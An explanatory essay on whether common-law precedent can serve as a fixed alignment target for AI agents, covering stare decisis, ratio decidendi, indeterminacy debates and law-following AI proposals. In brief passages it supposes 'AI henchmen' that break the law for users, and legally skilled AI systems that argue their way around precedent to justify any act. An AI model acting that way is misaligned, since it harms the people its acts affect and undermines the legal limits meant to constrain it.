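# Why common-law reasoning is hard to fix as an alignment target for AI

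## How precedent binds, and the proposal that AI should follow the law

Common law is law that courts make by deciding cases, rather than law that legislatures enact. It still governs large areas of law in England, the United States and many other countries with English legal roots, including much of contract law and tort law (which covers wrongs, such as negligence, for which a victim can sue). An alignment target is the standard that a developer trains or instructs an AI system to meet. Some legal scholars and AI researchers now argue that law, including case law, would make a good alignment target. Critics object that case law is not fixed enough because one decision can support several rules, later courts revise those rules, and courts disagree with one another. Judging this objection requires understanding how a decided case binds later courts.

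### What a decided case settles

In an invented case, a customer leaves a bicycle at a repair shop. The owner lends it to a neighbour for the afternoon without asking the customer, and a thief takes it from the neighbour's front garden. The customer sues, and the court orders the shop owner to pay. Two years later, another customer leaves a laptop at a different shop. The owner there cannot mend the screen and sends the laptop to a specialist across town, again without asking, and it vanishes from the specialist's bench. The second customer sues and relies on the bicycle case.

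Most court cases would not help that customer, because the parties disagree only about who did what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent comes from a case in which the parties disagree about the law and the court has to settle it. In the bicycle case, nobody disputed the facts. The owner argued that the thief should be liable for the loss, and the court ruled otherwise. In its judgment, the court would typically state the facts, identify the question of law, reason about it, rule on it, and announce who won.

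The binding part of a decision is the ruling, which American lawyers call the holding and English lawyers call the ratio decidendi. Suppose the holding is that a repairer who (i) has a customer's goods for repair and (ii) hands them to someone else (iii) without the customer's permission must pay if the goods are lost. Those three are the material facts because the holding depends on them, but not on the make of the bicycle. Suppose the judge also remarked that a shop may sell goods that nobody collects within a year. The decision did not depend on that remark, so it is obiter dictum (something said by the way), which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

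That statement of the holding already involves a choice, because it uses "goods" where it could have used "bicycles" or "anything entrusted to another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments rarely mark out their own holdings. Even when a court does write one out, later courts do not have to treat its wording as binding, whereas a statute has an official text.

Under the doctrine of stare decisis ("to stand by things decided"), a court must accept a binding holding because an earlier court made it. In the modern common law, it must do so even if the earlier court got the law wrong. The later court may not simply reconsider the question, as a person may when they doubt one of their own earlier decisions.

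The judge in the laptop case might simply follow the bicycle case. A laptop is goods, and the owner handed it over without the customer's agreement, so the owner would pay.

The judge might instead distinguish the bicycle case, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a material fact. The first repairer lent the bicycle to a neighbour as a favour, while the second sent the laptop away to be mended, as its owner wanted. So the judge rules that a repairer must pay if (i) to (iii) hold, unless (iv) the handover was a step in the repair. This is legitimate even though the bicycle court did not mention the purpose of the handover and its holding, on its face, covers the laptop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only two formal limits on distinguishing: the new ruling must keep every factor in the old holding, and it must still support the result of the old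 case. The laptop ruling meets both, since the bicycle repairer would still lose under it. A later court therefore has a duty to follow *or* distinguish, which is much looser than a duty to follow.

The last possibility is to overrule the bicycle case, which means declaring that it is no longer law. Only some courts have this power. The change normally applies to past as well as future conduct, so a court may judge what someone did last year by a rule announced this year.

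### Which courts bind which

Whether the laptop judge may overrule the earlier decision, or must follow or distinguish it, depends on where the two courts stand in the hierarchy. Vertical stare decisis is the duty to follow higher courts. In the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016), Lord Neuberger, writing for a unanimous court, called the doctrine fundamental to a common-law system and warned that without it the law "becomes anarchic". In England a circuit judge must follow the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court; a High Court judge must follow the last two; and the Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court. The duty is just as strict in the US federal courts. *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* (Barrett, 2013), written before its author joined the US Supreme Court, describes it as a rule without exceptions.

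Horizontal stare decisis is a court's duty to follow its own earlier decisions, and here practice varies a great deal.

| Court | Must it follow its own earlier decisions? |
|---|---|
| UK Supreme Court | Normally. Its predecessor, the House of Lords, treated itself as strictly bound until 1966, then reserved the right to depart from a decision "when it appears right to do so" |
| English Court of Appeal | Yes, with three narrow exceptions, one of them for the case where two of its own decisions conflict |
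| English High Court | Not strictly, but a judge needs a powerful reason to differ from a colleague |
| US Supreme Court | As a matter of policy. The presumption is strongest for decisions that interpret statutes, weaker for common-law decisions, weakest for constitutional ones |
| US courts of appeals | Almost absolutely for the usual panel of judges; the full court, which rarely sits, may overrule |
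| US district courts | Hardly at all |

Precedent also binds only within a jurisdiction. A US district court must follow the court of appeals for its own region, or circuit, but not those for other circuits, and as Barrett notes, the courts of appeals do not bind one another. If the highest court of one American state decided the bicycle case, every lower court in that state would have to follow or distinguish the decision, but courts in other states could consider it and still rule the opposite way.

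*Willers* shows how both features can arise in one dispute. The trial judge had to choose between a House of Lords decision, under which the claim failed, and a more recent Privy Council decision that pointed the other way. The Privy Council hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories, here the Cayman Islands, and much the same judges sit on both bodies. She followed the House of Lords and struck the claim out. The UK Supreme Court held that a judge in her position must do so unless the Privy Council has expressly directed the English courts to treat its decision as English law. The hierarchy therefore settled which decision she had to follow in England, but the Supreme Court accepted that the common law "can develop in different ways in different jurisdictions".

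### The proposal

The best-known version of the proposal is law-following AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues ask what an AI agent, a system that acts through a computer on someone's behalf, should do when its user tells it to break the law, or when breaking the law is the easiest way to do what the user wants. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are merely loyal and would break the law whenever that served the user. A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the phrase also names a policy of legally requiring agents in certain settings to be law-following, and the field of research on both the agents and the policy.

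Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that read the law in its ordinary language and keep up with it, using search tools to consult the "evolving corpus of statutes and case law". They would not require agents to obey every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk. They care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials.

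The proposal that AI should follow the law includes law made by judges. O'Keefe and colleagues list case law, along with constitutions, statutes and regulations, among the sources that everyone accepts as law. They think law is a clearer guide than ethics partly because courts can settle disputes about what it means. Of the three bodies of law on their short list, tort is largely made by judges, and American courts apply the broad phrases of the Constitution through precedent. An agent that read only statutes would miss much of what the proposal is meant to cover. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if every law-following agent took its law from the courts, one district judge might change the conduct of all of them at once. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country, but leave open how an agent should decide when the law is unclear.

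Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, use the wider term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Unlike regulation of AI companies, legal alignment builds the law into the design of the system itself. The paper describes three pathways. The first takes the content of the law as the target, so the system follows the rules that would apply to a human in its place. The second uses lawyers' methods of interpreting texts and reasoning from earlier cases, even where the text is a developer's own model specification (its written statement of how its models should behave). The third borrows legal structures, such as the duties an agent owes to the person it acts for.

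Precedent plays different roles in the first two pathways. In the second it is a technique, and some researchers already build collections of past decisions to guide how a system handles new cases. A technique can be useful without yielding a unique answer. In the first pathway, case law is part of the standard itself, so the objection applies there. Kolt and colleagues think judge-made law has an advantage here too, because real disputes have tested it, it becomes more complete as precedents accumulate, and it is far more detailed than the specifications AI companies write. They claim only that law supplies a lower bound on good behaviour.

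The strongest claims for case law come from Jack Boeglin, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania and a contributor to that paper. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), he criticizes alignment researchers for treating law only as an umpire that calls a foul when a system misbehaves, and argues that it could also be a coach. Courts have spent centuries on the problems that developers now face, such as how much discretion to give an agent, whose interests it should serve, how to read a vague instruction and what it must not do even when told to. A machine can learn from their solutions, which are recorded in statutes and case law. An assistant told to book "the best hotel" could learn from agency law that it must not choose the room that pays its developer the higher commission.

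In this proposal, case reports serve as training material. They pair many sets of facts with authoritative outcomes, and according to Boeglin, most other theories of how to behave have no comparable collection. Under stare decisis, these outcomes can "(usually) be counted upon" when similar facts recur, and the analogies that courts have accepted or rejected show how to extend them to new facts. A system might even infer the law by watching judges, as some learning methods infer a person's goals from their actions. All of this depends on the case reports being reasonably consistent, so the qualifier "usually" is important.

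### What a fixed target would require

Suppose the laptop shop uses a law-following AI agent to handle its orders, and the bicycle case is the only precedent. The owner tells the agent to send the laptop to the specialist without contacting the customer. For case law to be a fixed target, the decided cases would have to give one answer to whether the agent may do this, and that answer would have to be the same next year and in every court.

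If the laptop is lost, the shop has wronged the customer under the bicycle holding as first stated, but not under the narrower reading that a later court could legitimately adopt. A developer who grades the agent's conduct in training has to mark one of these answers as correct. Boeglin correctly points out that courts, unlike moral philosophers, must eventually give an answer, but concedes that it may come only after the event. The agent has to decide beforehand whether to book the courier.

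A higher court may overrule the bicycle case next year. Advocates of legal alignment regard such changes as a strength because, as Kolt and colleagues observe, courts and legislatures update the target "automatically", without any effort by the developer. An agent that looks up the current law can keep up with changes once they have happened, but it cannot look up a decision that no court has made yet. Because overruling normally applies retroactively, that future decision may govern what the agent does today.

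The customer may also live in one state and the specialist work in another, while the agent runs on a server in a third. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law could govern: where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, deployer or user is located. They suggest starting with the existing rules on conflicts between legal systems. Choosing a jurisdiction narrows the problem but does not remove it in a system like the US federal one, where courts of equal rank can read the same statute differently.

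The objection challenges case law on all three requirements. It does not depend on any weakness in the AI, since a system that had read every reported case perfectly would face the same choice over the laptop. But the requirements are strict, and none of the three works claims that law fully meets them. The main reply is that a settled core is enough, meaning the many cases in which competent lawyers agree that the law gives one answer. Whatever happens to the bicycle case, the shop's agent may not sell the laptop and keep the money, or threaten to publish the customer's photographs. Boeglin accordingly envisions an agent that avoids serious risks of breaking laws that carry real penalties and that the authorities regularly enforce. He responds to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that inconsistency obscures the law's high-level purposes more often than its application to particular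 facts. This reply concedes the unsettled cases, so its strength depends on how much of what people ask AI agents to do falls within the settled core, and on whether an agent can tell when it has left that core.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Close reading of judgments can show how many rules a single decision will support. Philosophers of law have long argued over how often the law leaves a case open, and whether a judge who decides such a case is applying law or making it. Court records show when courts overrule themselves and where they conflict, and statistics show how often judges disagree. Experimenters have given judges, and more recently language models, invented cases with and without a precedent to see what difference the precedent makes. American courts also have long experience with a rule limited to clear cases, under which officials pay damages only if existing precedent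 had put the illegality of their act beyond debate. The comparison with ethics also matters, because a developer who gives up on law must put something in its place.

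## Close reading of judgments: how many rules one case can support

Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether there is a correct method for choosing how broadly to word a holding, such as whether the rule in the bicycle case should refer to "goods" or "bicycles". A developer who wants to use case law as an alignment target needs a method that turns a judgment into the same rule no matter who applies it.

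### Goodhart's material facts

The best-known proposed method for finding the rule in a case comes from Arthur Goodhart's 1930 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Goodhart rejected the obvious method of copying out the rule that the judge announced, because judges often state their rules too widely or too narrowly, and some state none. *Ratio Decidendi* (Lücke, 1989) cites *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), where the whole judgment was a single sentence in favour of the defendants. Lawyers have still debated for generations what the case is a precedent for.

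Goodhart proposed to look instead for the facts the judge treated as material and the decision the judge based on them. The holding is that the same decision follows whenever those facts recur. He added working rules for finding the material facts. Facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the judge says otherwise. If the judge recites facts without saying which are material, all those outside these categories are material. If several judges reach the same result by relying on different facts, the holding requires every fact that any of them relied on, which makes it narrow.

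The facts a judge leaves out also shape the rule. Goodhart wrote, "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law." One of his examples is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors carelessly failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held the mill owner liable without treating the contractors' carelessness as material, so the case became authority for liability even where nobody had been careless.

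Often, though, the judge does not make the choice clear. Lücke recounts another of Goodhart's examples, *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), in which a woman died of shock after seeing a careless driver's vehicle endanger her child, and her husband recovered damages. Would a bystander's husband have recovered too? Goodhart answered that it depended on whether the judge had treated the woman's being the child's mother as material. If the judgment leaves this unclear, the parties to the next case will dispute it, and the later court will have to attribute a view to the earlier one.

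A second difficulty is that even when everyone agrees which facts are material, each fact can be described more or less generally. The American legal realist Herman Oliphant had made this point in 1928. Suppose that a father persuades his daughter to break off her engagement, and her fiancé sues the father and loses. Oliphant observed that the case could establish that fathers may induce daughters to break promises to marry, that parents may induce daughters or sons to do so, that anyone may induce another person to do so, or even that anyone may induce anyone to break any promise. There is no logical reason to choose one of these rules over the others.

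Oliphant thought that judges responded fairly steadily to the facts in front of them, so he did not conclude that precedent was a sham. He thought lawyers had lost sight of this steadiness by poring over judicial language, and had moved from stare decisis to what he called "stare dictis", standing by what judges had said. Kikuchi, in *実践としてのリーガル・リアリズム* (Legal Realism as Practice), treats the return to stare decisis as Oliphant's central claim.

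### The snail in the bottle

In 1959 Julius Stone, who taught law in Sydney, used the point about generality against Goodhart. His main example was *Donoghue v Stevenson*, probably the most famous case in the law of negligence. In 1928 May Donoghue drank some ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. A friend had bought it, so she had no contract with anyone. She said that a decomposed snail came out of the opaque bottle and that she fell ill. She sued the manufacturer, who argued that she had no claim even if all this was true. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled for her by three votes to two.

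Nobody ever proved there was a snail. The case went back to Scotland for trial, but Lücke notes that the trial never took place because one of the parties died. In a 2014 paper on the Supreme Court of Western Australia's website, Justice Edelman says he thinks the events probably never happened. This does not affect the holding, which depends on the facts the judges assumed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Stone's argument with the bottle, which could be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure someone if its maker was careless. Stone did the same for the snail, the manufacturer, the injury, the plaintiff and even the date. Lord Buckmaster, one of the two dissenting judges, had already seen how far the duty could extend. He asked, "If one step, why not fifty?" and wrote that if makers of food owed such a duty, so must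 the makers of every other article, and perhaps the builders of houses.

A simplified version with four facts shows how quickly the possible rules multiply, and how much of that variety affects outcomes.

| Fact | Narrow wording | Middle wording | Wide wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the harm | A snail | A foreign body | Any harmful defect |
| What it was in | An opaque bottle of ginger beer | A container of food or drink | Any article for human use |
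| Who the defendant was | A maker of soft drinks | Any manufacturer | Anyone who works on goods |
| What the plaintiff suffered | A stomach illness | Any bodily injury | Any loss |

Each fact may also be immaterial, in which case the rule omits it. That gives four options for each of four facts, or 4⁴ = 256 candidate rules. All assume that the defendant was careless, and all make Donoghue's manufacturer liable. They range from a rule about snails in ginger beer to a rule, which no court has accepted, that any careless person must pay for any harm.

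Suppose the next plaintiff swallows a wasp in a tin of soup and gets a stomach illness. A rule covers this case unless it requires a snail, ginger beer or a maker of soft drinks. Three of the four options fit for each of the first three facts, and all four fit for the last, so 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 rules make the soup company liable. The other 148 do not cover the case, but each uses a wording that hardly any lawyer would defend and that Goodhart's working rule about facts of kind would exclude unless the judges had said otherwise. Removing the narrow column leaves 3⁴ = 81 rules, and the soup company is liable under all of them.

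| Next case | Rules that cover it, of 256 | Rules that cover it, of the 81 without narrow wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Another snail in another ginger beer, stomach illness | 256 | 81 |
| A wasp in a tin of soup, stomach illness | 108 | 81 |
| Chemical residue in new underwear, skin disease | 36 | 36 |
| A wheel badly refitted by a garage, passer-by hurt | 24 | 24 |

The last two cases are close to real ones. The Privy Council held the manufacturer liable for the underwear in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), and an English court held a repairer liable for the wheel in *Stennett v Hancock* (1939). In both, the outcome depended on the wording of the rule, and a court that preferred one of the narrower wordings could have decided the other way. The exact proportions mean little, since they depend on the wordings in the table and give every rule equal weight, which no lawyer does. But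 the pattern would be the same with other wordings. When a new case is close to the old one, most differences between the rules don't affect who wins, and they have more effect as the facts move further away.

Lücke thinks Stone's scepticism is mistaken. In his modified version of Goodhart's theory, a later court compares the actual facts of the two cases by analogy, without needing to settle on a class such as "articles for human use" and deduce the answer from it. A fact is material if it helped to justify the first decision. This is probably closer to what judges do with the tin of soup. For the garage wheel, the court still has to choose which resemblances count, instead of choosing between wordings.

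The court's reasons also narrow the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they usually, but not always, support one level of generality over the others. *Donoghue* is an awkward case because Lord Atkin's leading judgment gave two rules of different generality. One covered manufacturers whose products reach the consumer with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. The other was his "neighbour principle", that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to those whom their acts closely affect. Courts long treated the rule about manufacturers as the safer reading of the judgment. In 1970, 38 years after it was given, Lord Reid said in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* that the time had come to apply the neighbour principle unless there was some reason not to.

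### Llewellyn's two views of precedent

The agreement over the tin of soup depends on rejecting the narrow wordings, and a court that dislikes *Donoghue* might try to restore them. Karl Llewellyn (1930), another legal realist, described how courts do this. He told new law students in *The Bramble Bush*, a book of lectures, that American courts use two contradictory doctrines of precedent.

Under the strict view, a later court looks past the earlier court's language to what that court had to decide. It can narrow the holding until it covers almost nothing: "This rule holds only of redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars." Llewellyn said that a court that confines a case to its facts in this way has in effect overruled it. Under the loose view, a case is authority for any point on which the earlier court chose to rest its decision, no matter how broadly it stated the point or how little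 the facts required it. The profession regards both views as legitimate, and judges use the strict view on precedents they find unwelcome and the loose view on those they like, sometimes in the same opinion.

Llewellyn told students to read every case twice, once for the most that a friendly court could make of it and once for the least that a hostile court would have to accept. He thought the second reading was harder, because anyone can quote a sentence from an opinion, but it takes skill to show that the sentence went beyond what the case required. A skilful judge can therefore avoid precedents that would bind a weaker one. If Llewellyn is right, there is reason to doubt that more capable AI systems will make case law a firmer target, since a system with more legal skill will find more respectable ways around a precedent.

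He returned to the subject in *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law* (1938), which lists several rival meanings of the "controlling rule" of a case. It can mean any rule necessary to the decision, whether or not the court stated it, or a rule that extends no further than the decision required, whatever the court said. It can also mean whatever some later writer says the rule is, rightly or wrongly, or anything the court said at all.

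American courts still disagree about how many binding rules one case can support. Most use a necessity test, under which a ruling is a holding, and therefore binding, only if the outcome depended on it. But *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) finds that federal courts often apply this test inconsistently. In the early 2000s the Ninth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for the western states, adopted a model that also treats a ruling as a holding if it *could* have affected a possible outcome. If a court rejects two of a defendant's arguments but accepts a third, and the defendant wins, the first two rulings made no difference to the result. They are therefore non-binding dicta under the necessity test, but the Ninth Circuit's model treats them as binding law.

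### Sixty-four techniques and fourteen steadying factors

Thirty years after *The Bramble Bush*, in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), Llewellyn expanded the two views into a list of 64 techniques that courts use on precedents and that lawyers accept. He called the resulting freedom the "leeways" of precedent. Many of the 64 differ only slightly from one another. If a court had to deal with the bicycle case, it could do any of the following, among other things:

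- apply the holding as the first court worded it, and say that any change is a matter for the legislature;
- extend it from repairers to warehouses, on the ground that the same reasons apply;
- restate it more narrowly, so that "goods" becomes "goods left for a short repair";
- dismiss the broad wording as dictum, since the case concerned only a loan to a neighbour;
- combine it with cases about lost luggage and stolen horses to form a principle that none of those courts had stated;
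- overrule it.

Llewellyn wrote the book to answer what he saw as a crisis of confidence among lawyers who had come to think that appeals were a lottery, though readers who stop at the list may take him for a sceptic. He argued that appeals were "reckonable", meaning that a skilled lawyer could forecast the results well enough to be useful. He attributed this to fourteen "major steadying factors" in the work of American appeal courts.

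Five of the factors concern the judges. They have spent their working lives in the law and absorbed its habits. Their professional office carries settled expectations about how to do the job. They have secure positions and are mostly honest. They decide as a group, which moderates individual quirks. Lawyers also know who sits on the bench and can study how those judges have behaved in the past.

Another five factors concern the standards that judges work with. The first two are legal doctrine and the accepted techniques for handling it, since even 64 permitted techniques exclude many others. The third is that judges feel responsible for reaching a just result, and the fourth is that they work in a tradition that treats each case as having a single right answer. The fifth is the style of the period. Llewellyn contrasted a "Grand Style", in which courts test rules openly against good sense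 and purpose, with a "Formal Style", in which they claim to deduce results from rules. He thought the Grand Style made results easier to forecast.

The remaining four are procedural. The trial court has already fixed the record of facts. The lawyers have narrowed the issues and phrased them in advance, and they argue both sides before the judges. The court must then publish an opinion explaining its decision.

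Llewellyn also gave great weight to what he called situation sense, a judge's ability to recognize a dispute as a familiar type, such as a sale between merchants or a repair that goes wrong, and to see what rule would work well for that type. He borrowed from the German jurist Levin Goldschmidt the idea that each recurring pattern of ordinary life contains its own appropriate rules. If experienced judges tend to see the same rules, they will reach similar results even when the precedents allow several. Experimenters have since tested whether judges share this sense.

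He estimated that a skilled lawyer could correctly forecast about eight in ten appeals. His evidence again came from close reading, this time of runs of consecutive opinions, so that he could not pick the convenient ones. But he knew who had won each case before he explained why, which weakened his evidence. Eight in ten is also less impressive given that appeal courts uphold more decisions than they reverse, so anyone who always predicted a win for the side that won at trial would be right more than half the time. Charles Clark, a federal appeals judge, and David Trubek objected in 1961 that the book made judges look more constrained than they were.

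Even if Llewellyn was right about reckonability, most of his fourteen factors are features of the appeal court, not of the precedents. The laptop shop's agent has no fixed record, no opposing counsel and no panel of colleagues to check its reading. It could still try to forecast what a court would do, so a developer might use that forecast as the target instead of the rule. That would work well for the tin of soup, but for the laptop it would give a probability, and the developer would still have to decide how much risk of illegality is too much.

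Situation sense poses a further problem because it involves value judgments. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo describes a judge who uses grounds such as justice or policy to choose between several rules that precedent supports equally well. He compares this to developers using alignment to steer a language model's choice between several plausible answers that its training data supports. If the comparison holds, a developer who uses case law to steer that choice will find that judges also relied on values when precedent supported several rules equally well.

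### A category that changed as courts applied it

In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948), Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who later became US attorney general, examined what happens over a line of cases. In his account, a court notices a similarity between an earlier case and the present one, states the rule it takes to be inherent in the earlier case, and then applies that rule to the present one. Because the court finds the rule by comparing the cases, the rule changes as courts apply it.

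Levi's leading example was the law on whether the maker of a defective thing owes anything to a person who did not buy it from him, which *Donoghue* later changed in Britain. Hunt retells the story in *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, and legal writers have long used it as a model of legal reasoning. It starts with *Winterbottom v Wright*, an 1842 English case. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster General to keep mail coaches in repair. One broke down and lamed its driver, Winterbottom, who had no contract with Wright. The court rejected Winterbottom's claim, and one judge warned that allowing it would lead to "absurd and outrageous consequences" without limit.

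The New York Court of Appeals found an exception in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852). A drug maker had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract. The jar passed through two druggists to a Mr Thomas, whose wife took the medicine and became very ill. The court held the maker liable to her because poison, unlike a coach, was imminently dangerous to human life.

Later courts had to decide what else was dangerous in this sense. The New York court said no to a flywheel in 1870 and to an exploded steam boiler in 1873. It said yes to a ninety-foot painters' scaffold in 1882 and to a large coffee urn in 1909. It is hard to state a property that scaffolds and coffee urns have and steam boilers lack. The court was still using the category from *Thomas v Winchester*, but by 1909 that category covered ordinary things that were dangerous only if badly made.

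In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Company* (1916), a wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held Buick liable. He said that the category of dangerous things had never been limited to poisons and explosives. It covered anything reasonably certain to endanger life if negligently made, provided the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without new tests. He distinguished the boiler case because the buyer there had run its own tests. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, dissenting, read the same cases as covering only things dangerous by nature. He said that a car moving at eight miles an hour was no more dangerous than a carriage with the same bad wheel.

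Cardozo wrote in *MacPherson* that the principle that the danger must be imminent does not change, "but the things subject to the principle do change." Levi's history suggests that the principle had changed too. After *MacPherson*, a thing no longer had to belong to a special dangerous class, because almost anything is dangerous if it is made badly enough. Yet no court had overruled *Thomas v Winchester*, and each decision had stayed close to the one before.

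In 1915, a perfectly informed adviser could have used the New York reports to make a good case either that Buick owed a duty to its dealers' customers or that it did not. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart later called the uncertainty of any general rule at its edges "open texture". Levi adds that a rule can come to cover cases that were once plainly outside it. But the courts took more than sixty years to extend the rule from poison to cars, and throughout that time a maker who sold mislabelled poison in New York would have had to pay damages.

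### How often judges use their freedom

Llewellyn, Levi and Goodhart's critics establish that respectable readings of a case often conflict and that courts have used the conflict to change the law, but not how often this happens. An opinion contains the reading the court adopted, and a careful reader can reconstruct others it could have adopted. The reader cannot tell from the opinion whether the judges seriously considered those others, or whether they chose the result first and found the rule afterwards.

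After reading thousands of American cases, Hardisty (1979) reported in *Reflections On Stare Decisis* that courts commonly write out the rule they are applying. But he thought judges might formulate that rule after deciding the result. In *Argersinger v Hamlin* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that no court may imprison a defendant who neither had a lawyer at trial nor waived the right to one. Hardisty found it more plausible that most or all of the justices first decided to reverse the Florida judgment and then formulated the rule. He supposed that rules have little influence on results in the most novel and difficult cases and a major influence in run-of-the-mill ones. He presented both as assumptions.

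Hardisty also noted that the books law students learn from are full of difficult cases, while most cases that courts decide are routine. The examples scholars choose for close reading have the same bias. *Donoghue* split the House of Lords three to two, and *MacPherson* became famous because it changed the law. A developer who judged case law by these examples would overestimate how often an AI agent will face a real choice between rules. Reading more opinions would only partly correct the estimate, because when the law is clear, the side that would lose usually has little reason to pay for a lawsuit, so no court writes an opinion.

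## Philosophical arguments over how much law is indeterminate

In cases such as *Donoghue* and *MacPherson*, judges had a real choice between rules. Philosophers of law disagree about whether judges have such a choice in every case, some cases or almost none. The answer affects how much an AI system could learn from case law about what it must not do.

### Determinate, underdeterminate and indeterminate cases

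To separate these positions, Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, compares two sets of results for a dispute. Set I contains every order a judge could imaginably make, however absurd. Set L contains only the orders that lawyers could reconcile with the legal materials as a whole (constitutions, statutes and decided cases).

- The case is determinate if L contains exactly one result.
- It is underdeterminate if L contains several results but not everything in I.
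- It is indeterminate if L = I, so that the law would justify anything.

The dispute over the lost laptop is underdeterminate. A judge who follows the bicycle case orders the shop to pay, and a judge who distinguishes it awards the customer nothing. Both results are in L. An order that the shop pay a thousand times the laptop's value is in I but not in L. Solum calls a case hard when L includes a win for each side, so the laptop case is hard even though the law rules out nearly every imaginable result.

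Some latitude is harmless. A duty to give to charity leaves open which charity to choose, but the duty itself is clear. Coleman and Leiter, in *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority* (1993), set this kind of latitude aside because the philosophical dispute concerns uncertainty about the rule itself, which is what the laptop judge faces.

Philosophers also distinguish indeterminacy of reasons from indeterminacy of causes. *Legal Indeterminacy* (Leiter, 1995) counts four things as legal reasons: sources such as statutes and precedents, accepted ways of drawing rules from them, accepted ways of describing the facts, and the reasoning that leads from rules and facts to a decision. There is indeterminacy of reasons when these reasons justify more than one outcome, and indeterminacy of causes when they fail to explain why the judge reached the outcome.

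Either can occur without the other. Suppose the laptop judge comes from a family of repairers and always finds for repairers. Anyone who knows this can predict the result, although the law would justify either result. A judge who takes a bribe may ignore a rule that gives a single answer. A question can also be difficult and still have one correct answer, as when an accountant needs a month to work out a tax bill. Because judgments can depend on more than the law, a developer who trains a system to predict them is also training it on their other causes, including any family loyalties that influenced the judges.

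### The strong thesis

The strong indeterminacy thesis holds that legal materials can justify any result in any case. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) links this view mainly to Critical Legal Studies, a loose group of legal scholars who became prominent in the 1980s. According to Yablon's *The Indeterminacy of the Law* (1985), a central assertion of the group is that legal doctrine never compels a particular decision.

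One argument for the thesis is that most rules have a counter-rule. In 1976 Duncan Kennedy, a founder of the movement, gave an example from contract law. Suppose a builder agrees to put up a wall for $1,000, then demands $1,500 for it, and the customer gives in. Under the usual rule, the promise of extra money does not bind the customer, who got nothing new in return. But a judge may find that they silently cancelled the first contract and made a new one at the higher price. The rule and the counter-rule cover almost the same facts. Kennedy thought a skilful judge really decided whether the builder had used unfair pressure, then picked the rule that gave the desired result. Joseph Singer generalized the point in *The Player and the Cards* (1984), writing that doctrines are "always potentially indeterminate" because judges can move the line between a rule and its exceptions, create a new exception,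 or stretch a vague standard until it displaces the rule.

Another argument starts from the values behind the rules. Contract law protects both people's freedom from one another and their reliance on one another. According to several of the critics, these commitments contradict each other and the law provides no way to decide which should prevail, so each party to a dispute can appeal to one of them.

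A third argument is based on precedent. In a passage Solum quotes, Yablon held that an experienced advocate can always find authorities to call controlling by choosing how specifically to describe the facts. Stone had made this point about the snail in the bottle, and Yablon extended it to every case. More recently, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Pi presents the claim as two theorems: examples cannot determine a rule, and neither can words. Pi argues that because precedents are examples and statutes are words, neither limits which outcomes count as legally correct. Pi concludes that any regularity in what courts do must have causes outside the law, such as social conditioning.

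Kennedy later took a subtler view. *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986) describes a hypothetical judge who sympathizes with striking bus drivers. The drivers have lain down in the road to stop the buses, and the law at first seems plainly against them. The judge looks for a respectable argument in their favour and may or may not find one before time runs out. On this view, the law constrains a judge roughly as wood constrains a carpenter, and the strength of the constraint depends partly on the judge's skill and effort. Kennedy thought that judges do sometimes apply rules, but that rule application is "never something that has to happen".

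If the strong thesis is true, the law has no settled core, and an AI agent could justify any act under the legal materials and would never have to refuse. Kennedy's version leaves a core, but a less secure one, made up of cases in which nobody has yet found a good argument for the other side. That should worry a developer whose system can produce legal arguments at almost no cost. But a new argument unsettles the law only if lawyers and judges accept it.

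### Replies from easy cases

The claim that law is indeterminate in every case fails if there is one exception, and Solum offers several. The first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, walking a dog does not violate antitrust law, and a homeowner who eats ice cream in her own kitchen breaks no law. A sceptic can add facts, such as that the dog fouled the pavement, but this changes the case, and the need to change it suggests that the law was clear about the original.

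Some critics replied that even the clearest rules are indeterminate. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least thirty-five. Girardeau Spann suggested that the number stands for maturity, so a court could admit a mature candidate of thirty-four. Solum answered that such a court would still have to reject an immature child of eleven, so Spann has at most shown that the rule is underdeterminate.

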